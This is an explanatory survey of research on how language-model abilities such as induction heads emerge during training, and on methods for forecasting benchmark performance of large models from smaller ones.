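Predicting a token by copying what followed an earlier occurrence of the current one normally takes two layers. A previous-token head in the first layer adds a record of the preceding token to each token. An induction head in a later layer attends to a token whose record matches the current token, and copies that token into the prediction. To find induction heads, researchers give the network a random sequence followed by a copy of it. During the copy, they measure how strongly each head attends to the token that followed the current one in the original sequence.

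Olsson and colleagues found that these induction scores rise abruptly early in pretraining. At about the same time, a bump appears in the loss curve, and the model gets much better at using information in the prompt. This ability is called in-context learning, and few-shot prompting depends on it. An attention weight can take any value between 0 and 1, so a strict scoring rule cannot explain why the rise looks sudden.

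The jump is over training time and has little to do with model size. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that size had no significant effect on the step at which induction heads form. Onset depended on how much text the model processes at each step:

U = 574,000 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

U is the training step of onset, B is the number of sequences per step and C is the number of tokens per sequence. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives an onset at about step 2,800, after 46 million tokens. With 512 sequences of the same length, it gives an earlier step, about 780, but a larger token count, 407 million.

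Across models of 50 million to 7 billion parameters, the predicted and observed onsets, counted in tokens, had a correlation of 0.986. Part of this correlation is automatic, because both token counts are a number of steps multiplied by the same number of tokens per step. But the onset varied little between random seeds when Aoyama and colleagues repeated six set-ups with three seeds each.

Whether induction heads form also depends on the training text. None formed when the training sequences were 16 tokens or shorter. Aoyama and colleagues suspect that such short sequences contain too few repeated pairs of tokens for copying to be useful.

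How sudden the change appears depends on the measurement. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reports that in a small language model, the induction scores changed mostly after about training step 8,500, but the connection between the previous-token heads and the induction heads had been strengthening gradually since about step 2,000.

The heads responsible can also change after the ability has appeared. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, examined ten checkpoints from each of three models that use about a billion parameters per token: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which has 7 billion in total. After 0.3 to 2% of training, about two-thirds of the final induction heads already passed Xu's test. Many other early induction heads later stopped passing, while new ones appeared. Only about a third of the heads that passed either early or at the end passed both times.

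Xu also tracked attention sinks, heads that direct most of their attention to the first token, whatever that token is. Their share of all heads grew gradually in Pythia and OLMoE, but in OLMo it went from 7% to 70% between two neighbouring checkpoints. These were 147 billion tokens apart, so that rise may have been gradual as well.

### Why a copying pattern can appear all at once

In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) mathematically derive an abrupt change for the first half of the induction mechanism. They study a network with a single attention layer, trained to output the previous token at each position. Their theory gives the probability of each attention pattern after P training sequences, accounting for how many weight settings would produce it.

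An attention head can spread its attention evenly over the whole text, as it does by default, or concentrate it on the previous token. Each pattern is more probable if more settings of the weights produce it and if it makes fewer errors on the training data.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that evenly spread attention has a penalty of 0.05 for each training sequence, because it predicts badly, and that copying has a fixed penalty of 15, because few settings produce it. The pattern with the lower total penalty is more probable. The penalty for evenly spread attention is 14.95 with 299 sequences and 15.05 with 301, so the most probable pattern switches completely to copying at 300, even though one penalty grows steadily and the other stays fixed.

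The theory of Lavie and colleagues also puts the switch at about 300 sequences, where the loss drops abruptly. They saw the same drop in networks trained with the standard algorithm Adam. The mathematics shows that the switch is what physicists call a first-order phase transition. In a simplified design called linear attention, the copying pattern developed gradually, so the suddenness depends on how the network calculates its attention weights.

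The theory identifies the most probable pattern for a given amount of training data. It does not predict the training step at which a network will reach that pattern or how that pattern changes with model size, and it covers only one simple operation in a very wide network.

### How many small jumps make a smooth curve

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Michaud and colleagues proposed an explanation for how language models' pretraining loss could fall smoothly even if the models acquire abilities abruptly. They supposed that a model's knowledge consists of many separate skills, or quanta, each of which a network either has or lacks. One skill they identified in the Pythia models is continuing a numbered list. They also supposed that networks learn the most useful skills first, and that usefulness declines as a power law from one skill to the next.

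Suppose, for example, that lacking the kth most useful skill adds k^(−1.5) to the loss. A network with only the first n skills then has an excess loss equal to the sum of the later terms, which is close to 2/√n.

| Skills learned | Excess loss | Reduction in excess loss from the last skill learned (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.62 | 5 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.063 | 0.05 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of skills divides the excess loss by about 3.2, as in a power law. If the number of skills grows in proportion to the number of parameters, the excess loss also follows a power law in model size. The loss also falls smoothly during training if a network learns the skills one after another. Learning the hundredth skill might raise a task score from 0 to 100%, but it lowers the excess loss by only half a per cent, which would be hard to notice on a loss curve.

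Evidence for this account has to come from individual skills, because skills would add up to a smooth loss curve whether they appeared suddenly or improved gradually.

### Different seeds, different outcomes

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* provides some of that evidence for jumps in ability as model size increases. In its addition experiments, the runs split into successes and failures even when measured by a continuous loss.

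The researchers counted a run as successful if it got more than 20% of the 40-digit sums right. The share of successful runs and their average accuracy mostly rose gradually as the networks grew. But none of the smallest networks could do the task, and highly successful runs appeared suddenly once a network had three layers or, in a separate series, two attention heads per layer. The researchers take these to be the minimum sizes at which a network can learn the method. Most runs succeeded only at larger sizes, so a developer who trains one network per size could greatly overestimate the minimum.

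Suppose that 20%, 50% and 90% of seeds succeed at three increasing sizes, and that a developer trains one model at each size. The chance of seeing two failures and then a success is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36. The full list of outcomes is:

| Smallest model | Middle model | Largest model | Probability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| fails | fails | succeeds | 36 |
| fails | succeeds | succeeds | 36 |
| succeeds | succeeds | succeeds | 9 |
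| succeeds | fails | succeeds | 9 |
| fails | fails | fails | 4 |
| fails | succeeds | fails | 4 |
| succeeds | fails | fails | 1 |
| succeeds | succeeds | fails | 1 |

The developer has a 72% chance of seeing one clean jump from failure to success, which is equally likely to come at the middle size or the largest. There is a 15% chance that a model fails after a smaller one has succeeded. Ten runs at the smallest size would have an 89% chance of including at least one success, which would reveal the ability before it became common.

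Changes in the success rate can also produce a U-shaped curve. When the researchers trained networks to count, with 250 seeds at each size, average accuracy fell and then rose as the networks got wider. Successful runs kept getting better in wider networks, but the share of runs that succeeded fell before it rose.

The retrained Qwen models show how averaging hides such splits. Across seeds, the distribution of loss on their training text had a single smooth peak, while the loss on MMLU questions split into groups. This is expected under the quanta model, because one skill makes little difference to the loss on ordinary text.

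### Attention patterns that arrive at random times

Baherwani and colleagues link the variation between seeds to jumps during training. They used Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size and checkpoints from throughout the 143,000 training steps. The tasks were copying a string, completing a repeated phrase, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people in a sentence received something.

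A model counted as having learned a task once it gave the right token the highest probability. Some of the smaller models never learned the copying task, but all ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million did. The training step at which a model learned it varied with the random seed, and larger models learned it earlier on average. The probability of the right answer stayed very low and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next.

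The size at which an ability seems to appear therefore depends on when training stops. In *The Kinetics of Training*, Dong (2026) followed individual Pythia models on a task that required inferring labels from examples in the prompt.

| Parameters | Step at which the ability appeared |
|---|---|
| 70 million | never, in 143,000 steps |
| 160 million | about 12,400 |
| 410 million | 3,933 |
| 1 billion | 3,822 |

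If training had stopped at step 10,000 for all four models, the ability would have appeared to emerge between 160 and 410 million parameters. After the full training run, it appears to emerge between 70 and 160 million. The model with a billion parameters gained the ability barely earlier than the one with 410 million, so larger models do not always gain it much sooner.

To find out what changes at the jump, Baherwani and colleagues compared the first checkpoint that had an ability with the one just before it. They ran the later checkpoint on the test prompt and recorded the attention pattern of every head. Then they inserted these patterns into the earlier checkpoint, one head at a time, without changing its weights. They next inserted together the patterns of the 16 heads that had most raised the probability of the right answer. This recovered most of the improvement, so the earlier checkpoint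 could perform the task without further training. In the copying task, two of the important heads had spread their attention almost evenly before the jump. Afterwards, one attended to the previous token and the other to the token to be copied.

The experiment is good evidence that the attention patterns were what the earlier checkpoint lacked. It also implies that the rest of the network could already use them, so some of the preparation must have happened before the jump. But Baherwani and colleagues chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt they used for the final test, which probably makes the recovery look stronger than it would on a new prompt.

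Each task also consisted of one prompt. When they tried several prompts for copying, the models learned them at different steps, so a score averaged over many prompts would rise less abruptly. The important heads also differed between prompts. In the largest models, a typical pair of prompts had about 26 important heads between them and shared only 6, which is still about five times the overlap expected by chance.

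An artificial task gives some idea of why these patterns take so long to learn. A one-layer Transformer was given 16 random binary digits and had to predict 16 more, each of which depended on whether the number of ones among three particular inputs was odd. The loss stayed flat for long periods between sharp drops. In the drop that Baherwani and colleagues examined, two attention heads began attending to the right inputs for one of the outputs. When the researchers pushed the network's attention towards the right inputs from the start, it learned smoothly and almost at once. With 32 digits and no such help, networks almost never learned any but the simplest patterns within 10,000 training steps.

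Networks with more heads ended with a lower loss. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head has an independent chance of learning the pattern, so a network with more heads is more likely to learn it. That could explain why larger language models learn these tasks sooner and more reliably. The researchers caution that all their language models had fewer than a billion parameters and that the abilities were elementary.

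### Predicting the onset during training

Even when an ability's onset varies at random between seeds, it might still be predictable once a run is under way. Dong argues that an ability of this kind needs several parts, which contribute little until all are in place. Dong disabled single attention heads in Pythia models in 32 test cases. Disabling one necessary head left a median of 17% of the ability, whereas 50 to 83% would have remained if each part had contributed separately. Disabling a randomly chosen head made no difference.

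In the induction mechanism, the previous-token head usually forms first, so it can serve as an early sign of the induction head. For five Pythia models, Dong estimated the training step at which each kind of head's attention score passed 0.5. The induction head took 1.241 times as many steps to pass it as the previous-token head. Dong then used this same ratio to predict when the induction head would pass 0.5 in six other models. For example, if the previous-token head passed 0.5 at step 800, the induction head would be predicted to pass it at step 993.

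All six predictions were within 25% of the observed step, with a median error of 5.0%. A version that used only one attention score, from step 512, had a median error of 12.8%. In a control test, predictions from 200 random heads had an error of 42.5%, compared with 8.7% for the previous-token head, so the early score contains information about the onset.

The six successes are weaker evidence than they seem, because five of the models were Pythia variants trained on the same text with duplicates removed. Only the sixth, with a billion parameters, was outside the range of sizes used for the fit. OLMo 1B, a model from another family, had a ratio of 1.244, which is better evidence that the ratio is general, but it is only one model. The measurements are also coarse. Pythia's public checkpoints go from step 512 to 1,000 and then 2,000, so Dong had to interpolate the crossing points. Other reasonable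 thresholds and interpolation methods gave median errors of 4.4% to 13.0%.

Dong's result is compatible with Baherwani and colleagues' finding that the onset differs between seeds, although Dong presents it as a counterexample to their claim that the timing is random. Because the onset varies by seed, nobody can predict it from a model's size before training. Dong instead predicts it from a measurement taken during the same run. Two seeds could form previous-token heads at very different steps, and each could still form induction heads at 1.24 times that step. Testing this would require many runs of one model with different seeds, and the six test models were not such runs.

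Induction may also be unusually easy to predict, since Aoyama and colleagues found that its onset hardly varies between seeds. Dong made no advance predictions for any other ability, but did check the theory afterward on the task of identifying who received something. The ratio there was about 2.1, which fits the theory if that mechanism has four parts.

Even if the ratio for induction holds generally, it gives developers little warning. By the time the previous-token head passes 0.5, the run has completed about 80% of the steps before the onset, and the developer has already chosen the model's size and started paying to train it.

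## Methods for forecasting an ability that small models lack

A developer choosing the size of a model needs a forecast based on smaller models. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) describe the hardest case, in which every available model scores at chance on a task and the forecaster must say at what scale, if any, a larger model will do better.

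Forecasting is much easier once scores have begun to rise, and most curve-fitting methods depend on that. A formula with breaks needs measurements close to the break. Wu and Lo predicted the rise by grouping questions by difficulty, but they first had to know where scores started to increase.

### GPT-4's loss and coding scores

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two forecasts of GPT-4's performance based on much smaller models. One was of its final loss on OpenAI's own code, which was not in the training data. OpenAI fitted a power law with an irreducible loss term to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the curve predicted the final loss accurately.

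The other forecast was for HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. Using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, OpenAI fitted the formula

−(average of log pass rate) = α·C^(−k)

where C is compute and α and k are positive constants. Averaging logarithms gives hard problems a lot of weight. If a model passes one problem half the time and another once in a thousand attempts, its ordinary average is 25%, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to a pass rate of 2.2%. A forecast of one average therefore does not directly give the other.

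OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and recorded its predictions for GPT-4 before training ended. The published curve, which covered the third-easiest group, was very accurate. The predictions for four of the other groups were almost as accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

The method needs problems that every small model solves at least once in many attempts, because the logarithm of a zero pass rate is undefined. It therefore shows that a developer can extrapolate a weak ability to much larger models, but not that anyone can predict an ability that small models lack. Outsiders also can't repeat the forecast, because OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size or training compute.

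OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict and gave the example of Hindsight Neglect, a task from the Inverse Scaling Prize in which the model judges whether a bet was worth taking. As *Agentic Large Language Models* explains, the solved examples in the prompt are correct but misleading, because every good bet in them wins and every bad bet loses. The model then sees a bet whose result doesn't match its quality, such as one with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $5 that happened to win. The right answer is that the bet was a mistake. Earlier models had done worse on this task as they grew, so extending the trend would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 did better.

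### Counting attempts until one succeeds

A model that scores zero on a test can still have a small success rate, which a longer test may reveal. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, lengthened the test by adding attempts at each question instead of adding questions. In their method, PassUntil, the model answers the same question repeatedly, choosing its tokens with some randomness, until r answers are right. If that takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. They set r to 1 or 2 and stopped after a maximum such as 100,000 attempts.

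Suppose a model first gets a question right on attempt 4,000. Its estimated success rate is 1/4,000, or 0.025%, whereas a single attempt would almost certainly have failed. The estimate for one question is rough. If the true rate is 1 in 4,000, the first success has a 10% chance of coming within about 420 attempts and a 10% chance of taking more than 9,200. Stopping at a success also makes the estimate too high on average. At this rate, the estimate averages about eight times the true value if sampling stops at the first success and about twice the true value if it stops at the second.

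To extrapolate, Hu and colleagues assumed that the loss on each token of the right answer falls towards zero as a power law in the number of parameters, N. The success rate is then e^(−c·N^(−α)), where c and α are constants. Under this formula, each tenfold increase in parameters multiplies the logarithm of the success rate by the same factor.

For example, suppose a model with 30 million parameters succeeds once in 100,000 attempts and one with 300 million succeeds once in 1,000. The base-10 logarithms of these rates are −5 and −3, so the multiplier is 0.6. Applying it again gives a logarithm of −1.8 for a model with 3 billion parameters, which is a success rate of about 1.6%.

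| Parameters | Logarithm of success rate | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million | −5 | 0.001 |
| 300 million | −3 | 0.1 |
| 3 billion (predicted) | −1.8 | 1.6 |
| 30 billion (predicted) | −1.08 | 8.3 |
| 300 billion (predicted) | −0.65 | 22 |

With one attempt at each of 100 questions, both small models would probably score zero, and a forecaster would have nothing to extend.

Hu and colleagues tested the method on two series of models, one trained on program code and the other on a mixture of code and general text. They used models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the success rate of a model with 2.4 billion. They tested the models on HumanEval, on working out dates and on naming films from emoji. They fitted the formula once to the average for the whole test and once to each question separately. Where small models never solved a question, they estimated the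 success rate from the loss on the right answer.

| Task | Actual rate (%) | Forecast from the average (%) | Forecast by question (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code series | 5.99 | 6.55 | 5.99 |
| HumanEval, mixed series | 4.28 | 5.19 | 4.40 |
| Dates, mixed series | 0.346 | 0.377 | 0.352 |
| Films from emoji, mixed series | 0.261 | 0.238 | 0.311 |

The best forecast was off by 0.05% of the actual rate, but the one for films was 19% too high. The forecasts also covered only a small increase in scale. The target model had 1.6 times the parameters of the largest model in the fit and, because the training data grew in proportion, used about 2.6 times the compute.

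PassUntil does not work on multiple-choice tests, because random guessing gets a quarter of four-option questions right, which hides any faint ability. It also failed to give a usable forecast for eight BIG-bench tasks that require following unusual patterns in the prompt. On five of them, the success rate rose faster than the formula allows. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts, so the curves had gaps.

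Hu and colleagues call the faster rise accelerated emergence. They proved that a chain of reasoning steps cannot explain it if each step follows the formula, because the hardest step increasingly limits the whole chain and growth slows. They suggest instead that a network contains several mechanisms for the same task and that the best one determines success. A mechanism that is weak in small models but improves quickly could then become the best one at some size, with little sign of this in small models. A formula with two mechanisms fitted the curves better, but it has more constants, and they did not use it to predict anything.

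### Thresholds in pretraining loss

Du and colleagues plotted task scores against pretraining loss instead of model size. They trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 tasks. As in other studies, models with the same loss had about the same scores.

On eight tasks, including trivia questions and reading comprehension, scores improved from the start. On the exam questions in MMLU and C-Eval, even continuous scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. The threshold was the same for the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of maths word problems.

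This could simplify forecasting, because developers can predict pretraining loss fairly well. If they know that an ability begins at a loss of 2.2, they only have to calculate how much compute it takes to reach that loss. But Du and colleagues found the threshold by training models that crossed it. Developers who have only smaller models would still have to predict it. If two models have losses of 2.5 and 2.3 and both score at chance, the threshold could be 2.2 or 1.9, or the ability might never appear.

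A small error in the loss threshold can cause a large error in the compute forecast. Lowering the loss from 2.2 to 2.1 takes about four times the compute under the Chinchilla formula, even with the best division between parameters and data. Extrapolating the loss is a second source of error, and Lourie and colleagues warn that it compounds small errors.

Four tasks shared a threshold, so a new task of similar difficulty may have the same one. But difficulty is hard to judge in advance. RACE, a reading test, has nearly the same format as MMLU, yet scores on it rose from the start. Du and colleagues suspect that its questions are easier.

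A loss threshold from one family of models may not apply to another. Loss depends on the text and on how the developer divides it into tokens, so a loss of 2.2 in one family is not equivalent to 2.2 in another. Measuring every model's loss on the same text does not fully solve this. When Snell and colleagues did so for two versions of the open model OpenLLaMA with different training data, the newer version began to improve on MMLU at a higher loss than the older one. Baherwani and colleagues found that even within one family, some abilities appear at different training steps in runs with different random seeds, so a single threshold may be only an average.

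### Fine-tuning small models to bring the jump forward

Snell and colleagues tried to estimate the threshold from models that had not yet crossed it. They found that fine-tuning on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models, which have a higher pretraining loss. With more fine-tuning examples, scores began to rise at a higher loss. A forecaster can therefore observe the jump in small fine-tuned models, measure how it moves as the number of examples falls, and extrapolate to a model that gets only a few examples in its prompt.

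They described accuracy with a flat line followed by a slope:

accuracy = B + A·max(E − L, 0)

L is the pretraining loss, B is the score at chance, A is the steepness of the rise, and E is the loss at which the rise begins. The method then models E as k·(log D)^a + C, where D is the number of fine-tuning examples and k, a and C are fitted constants. Setting D to the number of examples in the prompt gives the forecast.

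Suppose the rise begins at a loss of 2.3 with 8,192 fine-tuning examples, 2.2 with 1,024 and 2.1 with 128. Each eightfold reduction in the number of examples lowers the threshold by 0.1, so with 16 examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning, the rise should begin at 2.0.

To test their method, Snell and colleagues fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA checkpoints, which scored at or near chance without fine-tuning. They checked the forecasts against 7- and 13-billion-parameter models on four tasks: MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) and CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical). All four forecasts were within 0.1 of the true threshold.

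They then left out the later checkpoints to see how early the method would still work. On MMLU, it could forecast performance at up to 4.3 times the compute of the best model in the fit. The figure was 3.9 times on GSM8K, 2.3 on CoLA and 1.9 on CommonsenseQA. On GSM8K, a forecast from slightly more compute narrowly failed.

These figures probably make the method look somewhat better than it is. The margin of 0.1 is wide, since it can correspond to a fourfold difference in compute, which is about as far ahead as the method can forecast. The formula for E also did better than an alternative on the same four tasks, so the tests do not show how often a forecaster would choose the right formula for a new task.

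In a harder case, Snell and colleagues used Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters to forecast performance on APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. None of the three solved more than 0.16% of the problems without fine-tuning. They forecast that scores would begin to rise at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody could check the forecast because there was no larger Llama 2 model.

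Snell and colleagues do not know why fine-tuning moves the jump in ability. Fine-tuning might speed up a change inside the network or bring out an ability that the network already has. They also expect it to work less well on tasks that combine many skills, such as acting as an agent, so the method may be least effective for some of the most important abilities.

### From compute to loss, and from loss to accuracy

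*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta forecast the test accuracy of the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 in two steps. Meta trained models with 40 million to 16 billion parameters, using between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² operations, and identified the best model size for each amount of compute. From these, it first fitted a straight line relating compute to the loss on the test's right answers. It then fitted an S-shaped curve relating that loss to accuracy.

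For the science questions in ARC Challenge, the forecast was only slightly below the accuracy of the final model, which used 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, 3,800 times as many as the largest new model in the fit.

The long reach depended on older models. Meta added its Llama 2 models to the second step because they had used more compute than the new small ones, and so they helped to show how accuracy rises as the loss falls. Without such models, the S-shaped curve could be almost anything. Take two invented curves:

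accuracy = 25% + 70%/(1 + e^(20(L − m)))

with m equal to 0.8 in one and 0.6 in the other. At a loss of 1.2, both give 25.0%, which is chance on a four-option test. At a loss of 0.7, one gives 87% and the other 33%. No measurement at a loss of 1.2 or above could realistically tell them apart.

The loss on the right answer also doesn't show how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong ones. Schaeffer and colleagues found that shifts in probability among the wrong options make multiple-choice accuracy hard to predict, so the second step can fail even if the first is exact. Using Llama 2 models adds another risk, because they had different training data and a different tokenizer. Neither problem did much harm on ARC Challenge, but Meta presents the forecast only for that test.

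### Proxy metrics from expert solutions

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* uses measures of how well a model predicts an expert's solution both to rank training datasets and to forecast accuracy. For the forecasts, it tests 80 proxy metrics, each combining one of ten scores, such as how highly the model ranks the expert's next token, with one of eight ways of weighting the tokens.

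The researchers used checkpoints from a single training run of OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. For each of ten multiple-choice tests, they fitted a curve relating a proxy measure to accuracy over the first 80,000 training steps. They then used the curve to predict accuracy at the final checkpoint, at 1.4 million steps, which had used about 18 times the compute. For each test, they split the early checkpoints into two halves and chose the proxy that extrapolated best from the first half to the second.

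The proxy's average error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts based on loss on ordinary text and 5.5 for those based on the number of training steps. The proxy was the most accurate on five of the tests, loss on three and training steps on two. On MMLU the proxy's error was 0.1 points, but on OpenBookQA, a science test, it was 6.9 points, while the forecast from training steps was almost exact.

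This comparison mainly tests the link between the proxy and accuracy. A developer who wants a forecast before the run ends must also predict the proxy's future value. In a separate test on six harder problem sets, including competition mathematics and programming, the proxies followed power laws up to about four times the compute, with an average error of 3% of their range. The researchers have not shown that they can forecast accuracy on such problems, or that the curves hold from one model size to another.

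They also used the proxies to rank 18 existing models on harder problems. A combination of proxies chosen on four of the tests predicted the models' ranking on the other two with an average correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.36 for loss on ordinary text. This helps a developer choose between models when a test is expensive to run, but the developer needs scores from other tests on which the same proxies work.

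### A neural network trained on scaling curves

In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a network called NeuNeu to predict accuracy, instead of choosing a formula. They trained it on 9,504 accuracy curves from 66 tasks and 144 training runs, using models with between 90 million and a billion parameters. NeuNeu takes a new model's accuracy so far, the compute between measurements, and the probabilities that the model assigns to 256,000 tokens of text, and predicts a range of possible accuracies at a later point in the run.

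NeuNeu was trained on real curves, unlike a similar forecaster that Lee and colleagues had trained on artificial ones. NeuNeu also takes each token's probability as input, not just the average, because two models with the same average loss can be good at predicting different tokens.

In the tests, NeuNeu predicted the last 80% of each run from the first 20%. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves relating loss to accuracy. Hu, Pan and colleagues even gave those curves the true loss at every later checkpoint, which a real forecaster would not have. The tests included models with up to 12 billion parameters and one that was not a pure Transformer. On 13 tasks that were not in its training data, NeuNeu also predicted better than S-shaped curves fitted to those tasks.

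About 90% of the improvement came from replacing the fixed formula with a network that learns from earlier accuracy scores, and about 10% came from using the token probabilities. NeuNeu's ranges were also well calibrated, since those meant to contain the true accuracy 80% of the time did so 77.6% of the time. When predicting which of two runs would end with the higher score, NeuNeu was right 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the S-shaped curves.

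A low average error is weak evidence that NeuNeu can predict a jump. If accuracy on a task hardly changes during a run, a forecast of no change will also have a small error. On MMLU, NeuNeu's error was 2.0 points. Always predicting the average accuracy from the training runs gave an error of 3.9, slightly better than the 4.0 of a broken scaling law. A fairer test of whether NeuNeu can predict jumps would count only the runs in which the score rose above chance after the forecast.

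NeuNeu and forecasts based on a network's internal parts also need a training run that is already under way. For instance, Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, used previous-token heads to predict the onset of induction in tiny Transformers that differed only in their random seeds.

### What each method needs

For each method, the table gives the longest forecast its developers checked, as a multiple of the compute used to train the largest model or latest checkpoint in the fit. The figure for the two-step forecast instead compares Llama 3 with the largest of the new small models, even though the Llama 2 models used more compute.

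| Method | What the forecaster needs | Longest forecast |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's coding forecast | problems that every small model sometimes solves | 1,000-fold |
| PassUntil | occasional successes in many attempts | 2.6-fold |
| Loss threshold | the loss at which scores leave chance | none |
| Fine-tuning | a jump that small models show after fine-tuning | 4.3-fold |
| Two-step forecast | older models that show how accuracy rises | 3,800-fold, not counting the older models |
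| Proxy metrics | expert solutions and early accuracy scores | 18-fold, within one run |
| NeuNeu | many earlier curves and the first fifth of the run | 5-fold, within one run |

Most of these methods try to detect a faint signal of the ability in small models. GPT-4's coding forecast and PassUntil use repeated attempts, proxy metrics use expert solutions, and fine-tuning uses extra training on the task. All of them can miss a mechanism that contributes almost nothing until the model is larger.

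Forecasting with a loss threshold or in two steps requires knowing where accuracy starts to rise, which usually means some model has already passed that point. These methods are most useful to a developer who is catching up with an existing model or building its successor. For an ability that no model has yet shown, forecasters would have to take the threshold from a similar task.

NeuNeu can only recognise patterns that resemble those in its training curves, so it relies on similar tasks. Proxies that a developer selects using other tests have the same limitation. Both methods could give wrong forecasts for an ability that develops in an unfamiliar way, and the developer might not know that it was unfamiliar until the larger model had finished training.

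GPT-4's coding forecast and the two-step forecast for Llama 3, which extrapolated the furthest, both used some models that could already do part of the task. Snell and colleagues used small models that scored at chance without fine-tuning, and could forecast the ability of models trained with at most about four times as much compute. They consider that range far too short for high-stakes decisions. A developer whose models never succeed at a dangerous task, even after fine-tuning and many thousands of attempts, still has little basis for predicting whether the next model will.

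## How reliably small models predict large ones

Successful forecasts on a few chosen tests, such as Meta's on ARC Challenge, don't show how often task scores are predictable. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) checked all 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Samir Gadre and colleagues, who had trained language models of many sizes on several collections of text. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of the tasks, or 39%.

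### Six kinds of curve

For each task, Lourie and colleagues plotted accuracy against loss and fitted a formula that Gadre's team had used:

accuracy = 1 − ε + k·e^(−γL)

L is the loss, and ε, k and γ are fitted constants. When L is high, the last term is close to zero and accuracy is about 1 − ε. As L falls, accuracy rises faster and faster. The audit then sorted the tasks by the shape of their curves.

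| Type | What happens to accuracy as loss falls |
|---|---|
| Predictable | rises, with little scatter around the trend |
| Inverse | falls |
| Non-monotonic | switches between rising and falling |
| Noisy | rises, with a lot of scatter |
| Trendless | stays flat, or scatters too much to show a trend |
| Breakthrough | stays flat, rises abruptly, then levels off |

The other 28 tasks (61%) were spread over the last five types. Only the breakthrough type resembles GPT-3's addition scores, so fewer than 61% of the tasks showed a jump. Scatter in the scores could be enough to make a task look noisy or trendless. But some tasks with flat curves might still jump in models larger than any tested.

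The definitions are informal, and Lourie and colleagues accept that other researchers might sort some tasks differently. The 39% is the share of curves that had a regular shape, not the share of forecasts that came true. A task can follow the formula closely over the whole range and still be hard to forecast from the smallest models.

### How the set-up changes the trend

To compare models trained on different data, researchers measure their loss on the same text, called the validation text. The choice of text can reverse the comparison. The audit compared models trained on C4, a collection of filtered web pages, with models trained on RedPajama, a broader mixture that includes program code. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, the RedPajama models appeared to improve sooner when the validation text was C4, but the C4 models appeared to improve sooner when it was code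 in 100 programming languages.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model trained on C4 and a model trained on RedPajama both score 50% on a task. The C4 model has a loss of 2.9 on web pages and 2.0 on code, and the RedPajama model has 3.0 and 1.2. If loss is measured on web pages, RedPajama looks like the better training data for the task, because its model reaches 50% at a higher loss. If loss is measured on code, C4 looks better for the same reason.

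Other details of an experiment matter too. Ten of Gadre's tasks also appear in *DataDecide*, and Lourie and colleagues measured both sets of models on the same validation text. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose and fell in Gadre's results but followed a smooth curve in *DataDecide*. Gadre's team offered fewer answer choices, which raises the score from guessing. But the two studies also used different network designs, prompts and numbers of solved examples, so the comparison can't show that the answer choices caused the difference.

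The *DataDecide* models showed no trend on BoolQ because their losses covered too narrow a range. A trend did appear in Gadre's models, whose losses covered a wider range. Another test, SocialIQA, had to be left out because some of Gadre's experiments used software with a faulty answer key.

Lourie and colleagues warn that the two projects may share biases they missed. They limit their conclusion to current practice and think better measurement and fitting may make task scores more predictable. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues are more optimistic in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, where they report that the logarithm of accuracy follows a simple power law in training compute if the number of tokens per parameter stays fixed. The two results are compatible if much of the irregularity comes from comparing models that differ in several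 ways at once.

### Noise in the benchmarks

*Signal and Noise* measures how much of the difficulty in prediction comes from random fluctuations in scores. Over the last 30 checkpoints of one training run, for example, a billion-parameter model's accuracy on ARC Challenge varied over a range of 1.7 percentage points.

The study defines a benchmark's signal as the gap between the best and worst scores among models trained with similar compute, divided by the average score. Noise is the standard deviation of one model's score over its last few checkpoints, also divided by its average. If models score between 30% and 36%, and a typical model's score has a standard deviation of 1 point, the signal is about six times the noise.

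One study used models with 60 to 750 million parameters to predict which of 25 training datasets would be better for a billion-parameter model. A benchmark's signal-to-noise ratio accounted for 63% of the variation between benchmarks in how often these predictions were right. Neither signal nor noise alone was a good predictor of this accuracy.

They also forecast the scores of a 13-billion-parameter model on 30 tasks. Noise accounted for 43% of the variation in forecast error. Both percentages are based on correlations, so removing the noise would not necessarily remove the same share of the error.

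Replacing accuracy with the negative log-probability per byte of the right answer improved the forecasts on 73% of the benchmarks. The table gives the error as a percentage of the true value.

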